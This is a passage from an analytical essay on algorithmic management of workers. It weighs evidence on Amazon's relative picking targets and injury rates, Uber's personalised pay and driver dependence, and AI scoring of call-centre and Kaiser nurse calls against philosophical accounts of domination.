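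In its reply to the committee, Amazon said that its expectations reflect what a site's team is achieving in a given week, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. This restrains managers in one respect, because they can't demand 150 items an hour where nobody picks more than 100. Pickers could in principle lower the target by slowing down together, but they would first need a way to agree on it, and each of them would then be safer if she broke the agreement. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the state's labour commissioner was more critical, saying that California's quota law existed to prevent just this kind of comparison between peers.

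### Learning the system and playing it

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson describe how Amazon workers cope with these numbers. Beginning in September 2020, Cheon spent two or three hours a week for a year reading three online communities run by warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. She read them for at least 20 hours a week during two later periods, the second of which ended in June 2022. She also collected the 2,500 posts with the most replies from each community.

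Cheon then interviewed 16 members for an average of 81 minutes each. They came from 16 warehouses in 12 states and had worked there for six months to five years. Most were in their twenties, and none was a manager. Many others refused, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or suspected her of working for Amazon. Cheon had no access to the warehouses or the company's data, and people who join such forums may be unusually unhappy or unusually good at getting around the system. The study is therefore better evidence of what can happen in these warehouses than of how often it happens.

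Some workers had to find out for themselves that the scanners were measuring them. One wondered in his first week how his managers knew how many packages he had handled. Another assumed that a computer tracked everything, until she moved to a job carrying empty bins and learned that managers entered those hours by hand. Workers rarely swapped advice on the warehouse floor because they were busy and far apart, so they went online to ask how the numbers worked.

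They also learned what they call "tricks":

- A picker who gets a route with items far apart logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to someone else, and she logs back in hoping for a better one.
- One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them at her cart, which saved her the walk to each shelf.
- Another, with ten copies of a book to put away, scanned one copy ten times and then shelved the whole pile.
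- When someone needs a few minutes away, a friend from a nearby station scans an item for them to stop the idle clock.

The last trick gives the defence some support, because a fixed threshold that everyone knows creates a little freedom, even if its designers never intended it to. Workers in the study believed that the system ignored gaps of up to two or three minutes, and they used that time to go to the toilet or eat a snack. A supervisor who judged idleness by eye would give them no such guarantee.

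But a picker who uses these tricks to dodge a bad route leaves it for a colleague. Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw, and played, in a factory in the 1970s. Workers there competed to beat their quotas because it made a dull job bearable, so they worked harder for the company without anyone forcing them. Many of the warehouse tricks likewise keep a worker's rate up. When the target is relative, they probably also harm honest colleagues, because a picker who inflates her own rate makes them look slower.

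The tricks don't free workers from their targets either. One worker said that the 15 minutes he spent on a break counted against his rate, so he had to make them up later. His manager treated 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless he had an excuse. Another worker, who had helped to run the picking, described sending someone to pick for ten hours and forgetting even to say hello. She had begun to see her colleagues as numbers, which is roughly what relational egalitarians fear. Workers who are caught using the tricks can also lose their jobs. Amazon dismissed friends of one interviewee for sitting in the break room while clocked in.

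Workers also said that some managers hid hours in the system to improve their own figures, and that whether a manager corrected an error could depend on how well the manager and worker got on. One woman, whom the system had wrongly recorded as taking an hour's break, felt lucky that the managers knew her. The pickers in the earlier example who laughed at a team leader's jokes to get the light goods might now laugh to get their idle time deleted.

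### Pain and injury

Many workers say the job hurts them. In an online survey by the University of Illinois Chicago of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites, 69% had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion, and 34% had done so at least three times (Fortune, 2023). Workers in pain may have been more willing to answer 98 questions about their jobs, so the true share could well be lower.

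More recent testimony comes from the JFK8 warehouse in New York, where about 6,000 people work. Wajdy Bzezi kept hitting his hand on a metal shelf as he grabbed items, and one morning in 2024 he couldn't open his hand. He was off work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. He went back partly to campaign for change, but also because, he said, "I need the money." Open Society Foundations, which helps to fund his union's campaign, published his story in *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* in December 2026. New York's labour department opened an investigation into the warehouse in early November.

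Injury reports that employers must send to OSHA, the federal safety regulator, allow a broader comparison. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, which works for several unions, reports 5.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, against 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. An injury counts as serious if the person missed work or had to move to lighter duties. Lighter duties account for the whole difference. Amazon's rate of injuries that led to missed work was about 1.0, lower than the 1.4 or more elsewhere. An employer that gives injured people easier tasks instead of sending them home will produce this pattern, so each side can cite a figure that supports its case.

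Amazon and the Strategic Organizing Center also disagree about which warehouses to compare Amazon's with. Amazon prefers those that employ more than 1,000 people, because the buildings in its comparison average 1,400 employees. The Strategic Organizing Center replies that Amazon accounts for 79% of the jobs in warehouses of that size. This is a strong objection, since it means the comparison group consists largely of Amazon's own warehouse jobs.

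The latest figures show real improvement. Amazon reports that the rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) in its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, while the rate of injuries that led to missed work stayed flat. Applying that 16% fall to the Strategic Organizing Center's figure for 2024 would give about 5.2 recordable injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.7 at other companies' warehouses in 2024. Amazon also claims a 39% fall since 2019, but its injuries had surged that year. Critics who measure from 2020, when Amazon had relaxed its speed rules, find much less progress.

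### Is the pace to blame?

Heavy goods, badly designed workstations or inexperienced staff could also explain a high injury rate. The timing of injuries is ambiguous evidence that speed is a cause. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. But more people work longer hours in such weeks, so the count would rise even if each hour were no more dangerous. Internal reports that the Senate committee's staff reviewed do show higher injury rates in peak weeks, but longer shifts and staff shortages may be as much to blame as speed.

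The pandemic created a better test by accident, because when it began, Amazon stopped disciplining people for low speed and gave them more time off. An internal research team called Project Soteria found that both changes reduced the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Company leaders refused because productivity might suffer. Workplace regulators in Washington state had found a similar link between speed and injuries (Claims Journal, 2024). Amazon's overall injury rate also rose from 6.6 per 100 workers in 2020 to 7.9 in 2021. But the pandemic changed many other things about warehouse work, and Amazon was hiring quickly, so the discipline policy can't fully explain either the lower risk or the rise in injuries.

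Amazon says that its own economists found Project Soteria's methods flawed. It adds that a judge in Washington state heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the regulators had not shown the pace to be hazardous, and that the ruling survived an appeal. These are serious reasons not to treat the link as settled. Amazon also argues that speed can't be the cause because deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. This argument is weaker, because Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to moving goods closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery times don't show what happens when pickers work faster.

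On balance, pace probably contributes to the injuries, but nobody has shown by how much.

Software can make the same work safer. Amazon says its algorithms now steer workers towards shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The software can do this without ranking anyone or issuing a warning.

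The evidence that monitoring raises output is thinner. Many Amazon workstations offer games with a leaderboard, in which workers advance by working faster. An internal audit screen showed that workers who use the games were 20% more productive than those who don't. But this may be because quick workers enjoy the games more, and Amazon says that playing is voluntary and isn't meant to speed anyone up. The leaders who refused to give up discipline evidently believed that it kept output high. They may well be right, but higher output would not show that the targets limit what the company can demand.

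### A minimum for workers or a maximum for the employer

A picking target sets the minimum a worker must do. The defence succeeds only if the target also limits what the employer can ask. A fixed number can do both, as long as anyone who reaches it is safe from warnings however fast her colleagues are. Amazon's workers described their rates differently. One told the committee's staff that when people hit the number, "they push you to beat your best number".

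In a study called Project Elderwand, Amazon's own researchers calculated the maximum number of picks a person could make before the risk of back injury became too high, found that pickers regularly exceeded it, and suggested a way to keep them below it. Amazon didn't adopt the limit. It describes the project as a trial of forced breaks that didn't work. The Senate HELP Committee doesn't dispute that the breaks failed, but objects that Amazon kept using the breaks and rejected the limit.

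How a limit is calculated therefore matters as much as whether workers know it. If it is based on colleagues' output, it rises when frightened pickers work faster, even if managers don't change it, whereas a limit based on what a human back can stand stays the same.

Even a good target protects workers only if the employer can't get round it. After Amazon paused its write-ups for low speed in 2020, its managers wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety. New pandemic rules may explain part of the increase, but it is also consistent with managers switching to other grounds for discipline. If the company can replace the target on its own, the target limits it only for as long as the company wants.

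These conditions are a problem for Lovett's view that public, reliably enforced rules can be enough to prevent domination. Amazon would seem to meet Lovett's standard if it published its 5% rule and applied it without favouritism. But Lovett values such rules because people under them know where they stand, and Rosa could know the rule and still not know how fast she had to work to keep her job. Either a relative target isn't the kind of rule Lovett has in mind, or publishing a rule and enforcing it reliably is not enough.

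## Can app workers refuse or leave?

Unlike a warehouse picker, who can't turn down the next item even if she thinks her target is too high, a driver can turn down a trip that seems badly paid and wait for another, or open a rival's app. Platforms say this freedom protects drivers. Taylor's exit argument supports that claim, provided that workers can refuse a task or leave a company without losing much.

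### What a driver sees before she accepts

The simplest rule for dispatch software is to offer a ride to whoever can reach the passenger soonest. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group suing Uber over its pay system, says the company has moved from this kind of matching towards increasingly complex allocation, TaxiPoint reports. In India, platforms base their decisions partly on a worker's ratings, complaints, log-in record and rate of accepting orders, according to Kumar and Narayanan.

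The software also sets the pay. In Britain, Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the calculation uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed.

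An Uber driver now sees her pay before she decides whether to accept a trip. She also sees the destination, which she didn't in 2016. She doesn't see what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids her to ask. She also can't see what another driver would get for the trip, or whether a better offer is coming.

### Two drivers and the same £20 trip

Suppose two passengers at a station each pay £20 to go to the same hotel. The app offers one trip to Helen and the other to Petra. Helen also works part-time in a school and won't drive for less than about £13. Petra has rent due on Friday and no other job, and would accept £9.

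The software estimates how likely each driver is to accept a given sum, using months of records in which Petra accepted offers that Helen refused, but no data on anyone's rent. It then multiplies that likelihood by the amount the company would keep.

| Offer | Company keeps | Helen: chance of accepting, expected gain | Petra: chance of accepting, expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | £11 | 10%, £1.10 | 90%, £9.90 |
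| £13 | £7 | 90%, £6.30 | 95%, £6.65 |

The best offer is £13 for Helen and £9 for Petra. The company saves £4 on Petra's trip because she is in a weaker position, though nobody there intended to harm her. With some savings, she would have refused the low offers, and the software would now offer her more.

*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses estimates of workers' preferences to make offers attractive enough to accept while "avoiding overcompensation". In test scenarios, the algorithm beat simpler pay rules by up to 10% where groups of workers differed. The paper lists fairness as a subject for future work, but it describes ordinary engineering and nothing in it suggests ill will.

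If the company had to pay both drivers the same, it would pay £13, because keeping £7 twice earns it more than keeping £11 once. Petra would then benefit from Helen's readiness to refuse, a protection she loses when the company personalises pay.

Personalised pay doesn't always make the poorer driver worse off, though. If each passenger paid only £15, a company with a single rate would offer £9 and keep £6 from Petra's trip, because paying £13 would leave it £2 from each trip, or £4 in total. Helen would get no work. With personalised pay, Helen would get a trip at £13 and Petra would still get £9. So whether personalised pay harms Petra depends on what the single rate would have been.

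### Does any platform pay this way?

The law professor Veena Dubal named the practice "algorithmic wage discrimination". *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on several years of research among on-demand workers who were organising in the United States. Many drivers are convinced that the practice affects them. "It knows you need the job," says Mohammed Shirwa, an Uber driver in Rotterdam, in the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

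Uber says that it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use her record of accepting and rejecting trips to personalise her pay. It adds that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. Even the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, which wants to end dynamic pay, defines it only as "potentially personalised".

Much of the suspicion dates from February 2024, when Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and mentioned drivers' preferences and behaviour. He has since denied that the pricing algorithm uses behavioural patterns, as Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* reported. The remark and the denial could both be true if the software uses behaviour to decide which trips a driver gets, but not what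 each trip pays. A driver who accepts almost anything might then receive the worst-paid trips, even though each trip would pay any driver the same. Uber rejects the drivers' lawsuit as a whole, but its specific denials concern the price of a trip, not who receives it.

Differences between the offers on two workers' phones are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than they seem. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported that two brothers who drive for Uber sat in one room with their apps open and found that one got slightly better offers for nearly identical jobs. But small differences between the jobs may have affected the price. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, a courier in Edinburgh says that if he turns down an order at £3, the rider beside him may get it for £3.50 or £4. A simple explanation is that platforms often raise an offer after each refusal so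 that the job gets done, according to *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026).

But a rule like this can pay Petra less without using any information about her. Suppose every trip starts at £9 and rises by £2 after each refusal. Petra takes the first offer she gets, while Helen waits for a trip that two others have already refused. So Uber's denial could be accurate even if drivers who can't afford to wait earn less per trip.

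### What happened to drivers' pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange and its members. They used data that 258 Uber drivers had obtained under British data-protection law, which lets people request the data a company holds about them. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and the researchers compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure.

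Average hourly pay, after inflation but before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 if waiting for a trip counts as work, as British courts have held. It fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91, if only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one counts, so most of the fall came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Drivers in the study blamed the recruitment of new drivers, and one pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have them all on the road at once. Their complaint is serious, but it isn't evidence of personalised pay.

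Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues say earnings fell more in this group than among drivers in general, but the group's averages, £18.52 before and £17.07 after, show a smaller fall, so the size of the change is less clear than its direction.

The average share of the fare that Uber kept stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Uber also kept a larger share of expensive fares than of cheap ones, and on some cheap trips it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. The average share per trip therefore understates Uber's share of all the money passengers paid. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other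 costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70, though the earlier figure covers a period that includes the pandemic.

The researchers also tested whether a statistical model could predict pay from the details of a trip. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips. A model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay, about as much as similar models did before dynamic pricing. What drivers had learned about pay under the old system was no longer useful, but pay hadn't become random. The good fit doesn't rule out personalised pay, because the unexplained 11% of the variance corresponds to about a third of the spread in pay. If pay typically varied by £6 around the average, the model's predictions would typically be off by about £2.

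Drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers. This is compatible with the story of Petra, who accepts more offers and gets less for each trip. Hourly pay counts waiting time, and a driver who refuses fewer offers waits less, so Petra could earn more per hour than Helen and still get £4 less for each trip.

The 258 drivers volunteered through a campaign group and are a small share of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. Binns and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Uber told the BBC it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false". In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company says the percentage it keeps, averaged over a week, has been stable for several years. The study's own average is consistent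 with this, so the dispute is partly about which average to use.

### What it costs to refuse

Susan, a driver in Nairobi, told Human Rights Watch that her ratings fall when she doesn't accept trips or cancels them, so she accepts some trips in places where she feels unsafe. Platforms have suspended her several times. She said the suspensions start at 24 hours, then increase to three days, then longer. Human Rights Watch heard similar accounts of unsafe rides in a dozen countries (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

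Some penalties take the form of a lost reward. To keep the top tier of Uber's reward scheme in Lebanon, a driver must complete many trips, hold a rating above 4.9 out of 5 and cancel no more than 4% of trips over three months. In return, she gets shorter unpaid waits and priority for certain rides. A company has good reason to discourage cancellations, which leave passengers waiting, but much less reason to punish a driver for declining an offer.

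Fear of a penalty may push drivers to accept offers even if the software doesn't penalize refusals. A driver in the Oxford study described getting no offers after turning down two, wondering if the system was ignoring him, and deciding that he had better accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". He may have been wrong about the software, but he had no way to check, so, like Marta, he had reason to be careful about a penalty that might never come.

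How long a worker can hold out also depends on her savings, and someone with little saved might take a bad offer. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty-four couldn't have covered a $400 emergency, and another 64 would have had to borrow to cover it. The sample wasn't representative, so these numbers describe only the people who answered.

Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. At least once in the previous twelve months, most of them had been too short of money to eat properly all day. This makes it hard to believe that the whole group was accepting low pay in exchange for flexible hours, as a defender of the platforms could argue.

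### Losing the account

Forty of the 127 Texas workers had lost access to an account at least once, and 65 said they were fearful or very fearful of losing access. Platforms later cleared nearly half of those 40 workers of wrongdoing. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in one six-month period, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

These figures are closer than they look. The Texas figure covers a worker's whole time on the apps and includes temporary suspensions. If an app permanently removed a random 2% of its drivers every six months, it would remove about 18% of them over five years.

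Indian platforms ask workers for selfies to confirm that the registered person is working and in uniform. Such automated fraud checks serve a legitimate purpose, since a passenger needs to know who is driving, but they can go wrong. One worker told Kumar and Narayanan that he had sent a selfie in the company T-shirt and received a penalty for not wearing it. Another said that a friend sometimes used his account undetected.

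A driver in the same study said his platform deactivates drivers when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused it. One interviewee said platforms had deactivated workers who complained about conditions or joined protests. That would be retaliation, a different wrong from domination without malice, though the same unchecked power makes both possible.

Some workers also owe money for the job itself. A Nepali courier told Human Rights Watch that he paid the equivalent of about $2,362 to get delivery work in Dubai. If he loses his account, he still has to repay that debt, whereas Taylor's argument assumes that a worker who leaves takes little with her except her skills.

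### Bonuses and benefits in India

Kumar and Narayanan also report that orders slow down just as a worker gets close to a bonus. Suppose a courier earns an extra 300 rupees for completing 20 orders in a day. She completes 18 by eight o'clock, then waits an hour for the next one and misses the bonus, so the platform gets nearly a full day's work from her without paying it.

This claim came from interviews with executives, business leaders and worker advocates, not from measurement, and Kumar and Narayanan describe it as a perception among workers. There are innocent explanations. Couriers may come close to the target late in the day, when demand is falling, and they notice a slow hour more when 300 rupees depend on it. A platform could settle the question by comparing couriers who have completed 18 orders with couriers who have completed 10, when both are waiting in the same area at the same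 minute.

If the slowdown is real, it could have happened without anyone planning it. Software that sends each order to the courier who will cost the company least, counting bonuses, would tend to send fewer orders to couriers who are about to earn a bonus. A courier would then lose her bonus in much the same way as Petra loses £4.

The study gives a fair account of what workers gain. People can start earning within hours, and some platforms show earnings in real time, provide accident and medical insurance, and pay for skills training for workers and their children. Some log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. One driver said the app gives work to people from outside the area. These benefits are large for someone who would otherwise be unemployed, and a rule that drove the platforms away would hurt her. They also give her more to lose if the company changes her terms.

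### Free to leave each employer, but not all of them

Suppose Petra could switch freely to any of five apps tomorrow. No one company could then treat her much worse than the others do. But she would still have to work for one of them, or for some other employer, to pay the rent. This is Gourevitch's structural domination, in which workers who own no productive property have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour to those who do.

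Whether workers can leave depends largely on what counts as a reasonable alternative. Tom O'Shea objects that Gourevitch gives no test for this, which makes it hard to judge the cases of people who are self-employed or can live on a relative's money for a while. Bryan looks for a test in the work of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who considers an alternative unacceptable if it is both worse than the present option and particularly bad. Serena Olsaretti suggests that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need. By that standard, missing the rent isn't an acceptable alternative for Petra, but a warehouse job might be, in which case she would be free to stop driving but not to stop working for others.

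App drivers are an awkward case for Gourevitch because many of them own their cars. Bryan's revision handles them better. For Bryan, structural domination means depending on other people's cooperation or permission to do productive work, and it can affect even people who own some productive property and have reasonable alternatives to a wage. Petra has a car, a licence and the skill to drive, but without an app she may not find enough passengers.

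This definition needs a limit, because every baker depends on the cooperation of customers. The natural limit is how concentrated that dependence is. A baker with a thousand customers doesn't need any particular one of them. A driver with a thousand passengers would be in the same position if she could reach them herself, but she reaches them through a few companies. One of these, Uber, has 76% of the US ride-hailing market, according to Human Rights Watch.

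### Is the problem the labour market or the software?

Someone could accept all this and reply that labour markets are to blame, not software. People needed wages long before apps existed, and a dispatcher in an old taxi office could also work out which driver was behind on her rent and give her the worst jobs. Petra would still have no savings if a human dispatcher replaced the app.

The reply is right that software didn't create structural domination and that better software won't end it. It is less convincing about personalised pay. The old dispatcher could guess at the needs of a few drivers, but software can estimate the lowest pay that each of thousands of drivers will accept and use that estimate to set pay for every trip. A single rate lets drivers like Helen protect drivers like Petra without knowing them, and software can remove that protection even if the labour market doesn't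 change.

Software can also make leaving easier, because a driver can run two apps at once and compare their offers. That advantage would shrink if companies punished drivers for doing so. Some of the people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed worried that platforms check workers' phones to see which rival apps they use.

Three kinds of data would do most to settle how well exit protects app workers.

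| Data | Result that would support the exit defence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | When one app cuts pay and its rivals don't, most of its drivers soon move | They complain but keep driving for it |
| Earnings | Drivers in the same place at the same moment get equal offers, whatever their past choices | Drivers who rarely refuse get lower offers or worse trips |
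| Dependence | Drivers with no savings or other job refuse bad offers as often as anyone else | They keep accepting after a pay cut that makes others refuse |

Data from an experiment on a Polish platform for short shifts could help researchers study how much workers depend on app work. *Worker Utility as Hysteresis* (2026) uses 36,891 offers from a period when the platform raised or lowered pay by 10% to 20% for randomly chosen clients. Workers accepted 84% of the offers. The data include the numbers of employed and non-employed workers, so researchers could test whether a pay cut deters fewer workers where more of them have no other job. A stronger test would record each worker's savings and other income.

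To tell whether the software or the labour market leaves drivers badly off, researchers need to compare the same kinds of drivers under fixed rates and under algorithmic pay. If drivers like Petra do equally badly under both, the labour market is the cause. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using Uber's move to algorithmic pay in the United States in 2022. It finds that the change lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made pay more personalised and more unequal, while matching became more efficient. That points to the software, because drivers' need for work didn't change on the day Uber changed the formula. It doesn't yet show that the poorest drivers lost most. A full test would need Uber's records of every offer, including the refused ones, as well as information only drivers can give about their savings and other jobs.

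## What does constant scoring do to call-centre workers?

A driver can work out roughly what she lost by turning down a bad trip, but the effect of a low call score is often harder to identify. A call-centre agent may keep her job, her shifts and most of her bonus, yet speak differently to callers because she knows software marks every call. The software's defenders can fairly ask what harm a score does if it has no further consequences. Relational egalitarians would answer that it can lower her standing, and several nurses say it discourages them from using their judgment.

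### How a phone call becomes a score

Suppose Nadia answers calls about wills and probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's affairs. Software transcribes the recording of each call and labels who said what. Mistakes here affect every later step. If the software gets Nadia's words wrong because of her accent, or loses half a sentence when the caller talks over her, the transcript may omit a legal notice that she read out.

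The software then checks the transcript against criteria managers have chosen. Some checks need only a search for certain words. For others, such as whether Nadia explained the fees clearly, a language model can process the transcript and output yes or no.

Sentiment analysis adds a score for mood. Some products use only the words, while others also use pitch, loudness and pauses. They may score the agent, the customer, or the change in the customer's mood during the call. On a bereavement line, a simple program that counts unhappy words would mark down a call in which a widow describes her husband's death, however well Nadia handled it. A modern language model would usually identify why the widow was sad, but it might still fail to distinguish a kind silence from an awkward one.

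Finally, the software combines the results using weights. Suppose Nadia passes 45 of 50 criteria, which is 90%, and gets 50 out of 100 for tone. Her total score is 78 if tone counts for 30% and 82 if it counts for 20%. With a pass mark of 80, whether the call passes depends on the weight given to tone, and the manager who set that weight may never have heard the call.

A long list of criteria also makes at least one error per call likely. If the software marks each of 50 criteria correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 64% of calls will contain at least one wrong mark. One wrong mark in 50 barely changes a percentage score, but it can fail the whole call if a single missing notice is an automatic fail.

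### Bonuses and reviews in British call centres

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025 and also interviewed union representatives at eight centres. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but not always, so the share of agents whose calls get a mood score is probably somewhat lower.

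Employers told workers the software would be more consistent and objective than a supervisor who listens to a sample of calls. Pannini and Benassi accept that analysing every call makes it easier to spot recurring problems and training needs. But some workers saw their scores drop after the software arrived and couldn't find out why. Managers and the software's developers usually say it analyses only the technical content of a call. Many of the union representatives doubted this and suspected it might also score tone, be affected by accents or disadvantage neurodivergent staff.

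The reassurance is hard to reconcile with the representatives' statement that sentiment-related measures can change an agent's variable pay by up to 40%. The software may score only the customer's mood, but then agents' pay would depend partly on how upset their callers are. The 40% applies only to the bonus. An agent who earns £2,000 a month plus a £300 bonus would have at most £120 at stake, or about 5% of her pay. The figure is also a maximum reported by representatives, not an average from payslips.

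At some of the call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while at others a review is hard to get. Workers seemed less negative about the software where they could more easily challenge a score and have a manager correct it. The reviews may not explain all of this difference, because employers that offer them may also treat staff better in other ways. Feeling fairly treated is also weak evidence of fair treatment, as the underpaid Minecraft players showed. Pannini and Benassi found that many managers barely understand how the algorithms produce the scores, which limits what a review can achieve.

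Besides accuracy, the representatives were concerned that employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software, which left them little room to influence how scores would affect pay or discipline. Agents could make the same complaint even if all their scores were correct.

### Co-op's answer to its critics

Co-op Legal Services, part of a British grocery and funerals group, advises the public on wills, probate and estates. In October 2026 the Guardian reported a whistleblower's account of software from OpenAI that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call. It produces a percentage score, along with passes and fails, which managers use to analyse staff performance. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) quotes an anonymous member of staff who said this was "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes" because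 the software monitors every word. The worker described distrust but did not mention any penalty.

The company rejects the description of its system as "oppressive and dystopian". It says that reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards high, coach staff and meet its regulator's requirements, and that human judgment remains central. It has received no formal complaint or grievance about the software, and staff did not criticise the software in a recent survey.

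This is a reasonable defence of checking calls. Bereaved clients may not notice bad legal advice until it has cost them money, so someone ought to look for it. The lack of grievances is weaker evidence, because the system was only a couple of months old and covered dozens of staff, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), and the worker who objected did so anonymously.

Tech Times UK also repeats the Guardian's report that Co-op uses the data partly to find ways to increase sales. If so, an agent who hears that the scoring keeps empathy at the heart of the service has reason to wonder which calls will score well. Co-op's stated aims don't obviously require a score for each person. Burger King is testing a headset assistant in 500 American restaurants that detects phrases such as "please" and "thank you". It says it uses the results to understand patterns of service and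 coach staff, and doesn't score employees on particular phrases. A law firm has stronger reasons to check individual calls, because one wrong answer can harm a client, but that is a better reason to check the advice than to grade the agent's manner.

### The nurse who held back

Advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health company, take calls from patients and decide how urgently they need care. Seven current and former nurses described the work in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). They said nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and that call time affects their monthly scores. Software also predicts each day whether nurses are being unproductive or answering too slowly.

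In 2025, a nurse took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer. The nurse first thought the woman was suicidal, then realised that she was in shock and needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but stopped herself because she feared that "going off script" would lower her monthly score and earn her a reprimand.

Software that scores empathy doesn't explain this, because the dates don't fit. Kaiser began testing a tool that rated empathy and tone in the summer of 2024, and the test ended that November. By the time of this call, the nurse's fears were about length and the script. An accurate empathy tool would have rewarded her for staying on the line, though one nurse said the version they tried "would grade us wrong all the time".

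Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a Kaiser nurse and union steward, once stayed on the phone for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. She knew the call would distort her average for weeks. Suppose a nurse takes 80 calls a week, averaging 14.5 minutes each. If one of those calls lasts 65 minutes instead, her average for that week rises to about 15.1. To bring her two-week average back to 14.5, she must cut about 38 seconds from each of the next 80 calls. A manager who watches an average can therefore pressure nurses to shorten calls that nobody would think too long.

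Sanchez has gone with colleagues to meetings where managers found that their only fault was not finishing within 15 minutes. She has not seen anyone lose a job over it. Pa Vue, another nurse, recalled losing marks for repeating advice to a patient with a possible heart problem. As a union representative, she has also seen nurses get lower scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendation. Charlotte Capulong, who has worked in nurse call centres for 22 years, said managers tell nurses to give no more than two or three pieces of advice per call.

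Kaiser denies that it judges staff by their average call length or holds them to time limits, and says that people review and oversee its quality tools. It would not answer questions about the empathy software.

Both accounts could be partly true. A manager might raise long calls in meetings even though the scorecard has no line for length, and a nurse who keeps to the script and gives three pieces of advice will usually finish sooner. But the nurses also said call time counts towards their scores, and Kaiser says it doesn't. The scorecards and the notes from performance meetings would show who is right.

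### Bargaining since the nurses spoke

The nurses' contract was due to expire on 31 August 2026. Kaiser Permanente and the California Nurses Association, whose 25,000 members at Kaiser include about 1,000 call-centre nurses, met five times in July. Kaiser's *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (2026) lists seven subjects they had discussed, including disaster preparedness and travel nurses, but AI is not on the list.

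On 1 September nurses picketed 22 Kaiser sites without stopping work. Their main demands were better staffing and a voice in how the company uses AI, according to KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026). In National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals*, one nurse says that new technology must be tested and regulated, and that nurses must be included in discussions about introducing it. According to The Almanac, Kaiser replied that its technology supports nurses' clinical judgment rather than replacing it, and that the existing contract contains these principles. The union says the contract also requires Kaiser to tell it about new technology, but that the company sometimes doesn't.

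Kaiser has negotiated with other unions about AI, with mixed results. In 2025 it agreed with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 workers, to include workers' views at every stage, from identifying a problem to designing a tool and training staff. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* calls it the first comprehensive agreement of its kind by a major American healthcare employer. The agreement doesn't cover the advice nurses, who belong to a different union. In June 2026, Kaiser told its therapists in Northern California that their union had rejected its AI proposal and that talks were at a standstill after 34 sessions (Kaiser Permanente, 2026).

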